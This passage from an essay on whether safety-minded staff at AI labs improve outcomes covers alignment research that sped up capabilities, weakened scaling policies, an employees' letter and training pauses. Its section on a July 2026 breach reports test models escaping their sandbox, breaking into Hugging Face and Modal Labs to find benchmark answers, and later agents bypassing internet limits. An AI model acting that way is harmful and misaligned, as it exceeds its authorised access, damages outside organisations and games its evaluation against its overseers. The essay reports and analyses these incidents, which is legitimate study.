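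Ngo's history seems to be the strongest challenge to Critch's exemption for technical safety researchers. It argues that people working on alignment did a great deal to build the systems they feared. Ngo begins with Christiano and the others who developed RLHF, because they needed models good enough to learn from the feedback. Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values, and this became one of his reasons for scaling up GPT-2 and then GPT-3.

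Ngo believes Christiano opposed that strategy inside OpenAI. But Ngo can find no public criticism by Christiano from his years there, so outsiders took Christiano's thoughtfulness as a point in favour of the company's overall direction. Ngo's description of Christiano is the closest example of standing nearby in this history, even though Christiano had a real safety job.

ChatGPT also came out of a project with a safety justification. In 2021 the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman was building WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. Ngo remembers him arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, which persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join. ChatGPT, which someone on the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", then inherited much of WebGPT's code.

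At DeepMind, senior researchers had expected general intelligence to come from agents learning in simulated worlds. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI, persuaded them to take language models more seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led Sparrow, which used RLHF to turn a language model into a chatbot. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said he had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy. In its first paper, Anthropic described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly. Ngo complains that no such assistant existed, so Anthropic had to invent one before it could align it.

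Two arguments made this work seem harmless. The first was that progress now would use up an "overhang", a store of easy improvements or unused resources that might otherwise produce a sudden and dangerous jump later. Ngo notes that safety-minded people used this argument to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public awareness, until almost nothing remained that could slow AI down afterwards. The second was replaceability. Researchers at each lab could say that someone else would build the chatbot if they didn't, but the most likely builder was a team at another lab whose members also worried about alignment and made the same argument.

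Ngo thinks that people who keep producing the opposite of what they say they want should not have great power, whatever their intentions, though he does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. He includes himself among these people. He joined OpenAI largely for the money, prestige and closeness to power. When Altman argued that faster research would make AI safer by reducing an overhang of unused chips, Ngo avoided considering that Altman might not mean it, until he heard of Altman's plan to raise enormous sums to build chip factories. The engineers Critch expects to rationalise would probably never write such an account.

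Critics of Ngo's essay accept much of its account but disagree about what follows from it. Sam, who leads the team at Anthropic that studies how people can oversee AI more capable than themselves, says he would have made Christiano's choices. He argues that researchers have to try the simple method first, or they can't tell whether the complicated one adds anything. He also thinks progress on alignment will nearly always help sell AI, since many of the faults customers notice are failures of alignment. So he doesn't think evidence of acceleration settles the matter until someone has weighed it against the benefits. Current models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor. He would reconsider his career if a careful accounting showed the work had made things worse.

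Ngo answers that nobody can do that accounting reliably, and that many things went better than expected through luck. That is reasonable, but it weakens his case against the researchers. If we can't estimate what would have happened without them, we don't know that they produced the opposite of what they wanted. We do know that they advanced capabilities while citing safety as a reason, which is enough to make their reasons suspect.

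It isn't even settled how much RLHF mattered to ChatGPT. Ngo notes that in OpenAI's test, a small model trained with RLHF beat a model a hundred times larger that had learned from examples. That counts against Christiano's claim that examples would have done nearly as well. But Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out to Ngo that OpenAI had trained the small model to please the same kind of people who then judged it, so the test probably made it look better than it was.

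A second critic, Jan, belongs to a research group in Prague that did what Ngo recommends. In early 2023 its members discussed several easy ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to think before answering, and decided not to publish. Nobody gave them credit, and for the next two years the group struggled to keep staff and raise money. Jan adds that people listened to Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, because he had first worked at OpenAI, and that a wiser Kokotajlo who never joined would have received far less attention. Ngo partly agrees. He thinks most of what he and Kokotajlo gained at OpenAI was practice in dealing with people who mislead others, but says that neither of them planned this and that most alignment researchers there got worse at it.

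### The policy that other labs followed

Anthropic's defenders can point to one occasion when rivals seemed to follow its lead. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the training and release of more capable models to tests for dangerous abilities and to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three policies set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were too weak for the danger.

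The order of events suggests that Anthropic influenced the others, but it wasn't the only influence. The British government asked leading companies to describe their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and at a second summit in Seoul sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had helped develop the idea and advised Anthropic on its policy. METR grew out of an organisation that Christiano set up after he left OpenAI, so if anyone's time as an insider deserves credit for these policies, his may deserve as much as that of the people who stayed.

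In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic had been the first lab to adopt this condition, less than two and a half years earlier, and it was what most distinguished these policies from a list of good practices. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI had similarly allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without similar protection.

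Anthropic probably had more employees worried about catastrophe than any other lab, and they didn't prevent this. Some may have agreed with it. A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, as the race models predict. But outsiders who had trusted the original pledge because of who worked at Anthropic were wrong about how much it would bind the company under pressure.

### The July breach and the employees' letter

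In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research before capabilities outstrip control*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in software meant to isolate them, got onto the internet and inferred that the AI company Hugging Face might be storing the answers. They broke into its systems to look for the answers. The Indian Express's *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI progress* reports that they also attacked another company, Modal Labs.

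Measuring how well a model can hack is usually a safety task, so people with safety duties probably helped set up the test that went wrong. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Hugging Face's security staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI said its own security team had independently noticed strange activity. Neither company has said that an engineer outside security raised the alarm.

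A week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that no company or country could easily slow down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow the whole field. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

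akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. More people signed over the following days. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, quotes an estimate that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff and 3.3 percent of OpenAI's had signed. The same estimate gives 1.9 percent for Google, but it seems to divide signatories from the whole of Google by the staff of DeepMind alone, so the true share at DeepMind is lower.

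Nobody has published a count of how many of these people had capabilities jobs, and their job titles give only a rough minimum. Of about the first 530 people on the list, some 20 have titles that mention training, reinforcement learning, inference (running finished models), reasoning or robotics. Around 30 have titles that mention safety, security or something close to it. Five of the 20 work on pretraining at OpenAI, in teams much like the one that wants to hire the graduate. Most of the others give no title or only "Member of Technical Staff", which can describe almost any technical job. Coxon, then a pretraining researcher at Anthropic, and several well-known safety researchers are listed without titles.

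At least some capabilities staff were therefore willing to say publicly that AI might soon progress faster than people could control it. A year earlier, Neel Nanda had doubted that even 50 lab employees would call for everyone to shut down. He and more than a thousand others signed this letter, but it is milder than the call he described, so his prediction remains untested. Some signers have serious doubts about slowing down at all. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

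The letter appears not to have reversed any decision. Google's managers had to give way to the Project Maven protesters, but this letter's signatories already included leaders such as Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request, and Anthropic referred to research on the same problem that it had published the month before. Two outside nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that Schulman hoped it would create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. That benefit is plausible, since an employee who wants to raise the subject at work now knows that over a thousand colleagues and competitors, some of them senior to her boss, agree with her.

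The letter also complicates Critch's account of reassurance. The signatories warned the public that the situation was dangerous, but thezvi wrote that their support noticeably increased his hope that humanity would survive. He had learned that many people inside the labs were frightened, and this encouraged him because they might act on their fear. Whether he was right to be encouraged depends on what they did next.

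### Who stopped the training runs

Several training runs stopped after July. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that for two weeks in August the company paused reinforcement learning meant for products, and that it held back its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By then, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

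In September an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its internet access during training and questioned an outside chatbot. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) linked this incident to OpenAI's decision to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

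In nearly all these cases, incidents came first, and the people who could document them mostly worked in security, testing or safety. The letter probably wasn't the main cause, because by the day after it appeared, thezvi was referring to a podcast in which Altman said that OpenAI had at least partly halted its work to fix the problem. An engineer on one of the affected runs may have argued for stopping it, but there is no public account of this.

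Senior capabilities staff may have mattered more. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer are responsible for improving its models, and both publicly asked for ways to slow the field three weeks before the August pause. People in those positions can stop a training run without having to persuade anyone. If their concern made the decision to pause easier, that supports 80,000 Hours' 2023 advice that influence over specific decisions comes with being very senior, which doesn't help a graduate who would start on call for hardware faults.

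Competition still limited what they could do. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that leading figures agreed a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no lab felt able to start one alone. The pauses that did happen were short or followed a failure the company could not ignore. None was the coordinated slowdown that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for.

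### Pressure from outside

The US government responded with a voluntary accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in late September. The accord is 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026). The companies agreed to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said the accord lacked the specific guidelines for tests and transparency that were in the commitments companies had made under President Biden.

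Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace earlier that month, shortly after Coxon's resignation. Some critics suspected them of trying to please investors before their companies went public, and of preparing for elections in which many voters opposed data centres. The critics may be too cynical about Amodei, who had signed the July letter before Coxon resigned. But a worried employee can't control how executives use her concerns, and in this case the executives' version of those concerns reached the White House.

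In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them, and posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who was right. Even so, an employee thinking of collecting evidence about a dangerous model now has a reason to find out exactly what her contract allows. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law".

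In December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, and they committed to minimum internal standards by the same day. These measures could create more jobs with real safety duties. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned before the meeting that companies can put undue pressure on evaluators, whether in-house or hired from outside.

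Voters had meanwhile given Congress a reason to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in the midterms, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies. None of this depended on anyone taking a capabilities job, although employees who know what happened inside the labs could be useful witnesses.

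### The same lab without its worried staff

We can't know what concerned employees have changed, because we can't see how OpenAI or Anthropic would have developed over the same years with equally skilled people who didn't worry about catastrophe. The closest evidence available is comparisons between labs and between periods, and both are hard to interpret.

When Elon Musk's lab xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it published no tests for dangerous capabilities, though Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all made such tests part of their policies. A year later, thezvi found xAI's staff conspicuously missing from the employees' letter. Labs that employ more worried people do seem to take more precautions, but the difference could be just as large if those employees had no influence. A lab's founders choose both its policies and many of its first employees, and worried people apply to companies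 that already look careful.

Incidents are also hard to compare, because a lab that never looks for dangerous behaviour will have fewer on record. The worst incidents that became public in 2026 happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, which have many safety researchers, but those companies also had some of the most capable models, tested them hard and disclosed at least some of the failures.

Comparing OpenAI before and after the 2024 departures looks like a better test, because a single company lost many of its concerned staff in a short time. OpenAI loosened its safety framework within a year and had a serious breach within about two years. But over the same period its models became far more powerful and its rivals caught up, so the same things might have happened even with a fully staffed Superalignment team.

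The public record also leaves out decisions that never became news. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, a decision that can be publicly dated, though OpenAI released its chatbot anyway. When an engineer quietly talks her manager out of a careless experiment, or tries and fails, there is no public record of it. Minutes of release meetings would show some of these successes and failures. If the new committee chairs obtain them, researchers could count how often someone without safety duties objected, and note what the objection was and whether the launch date moved.
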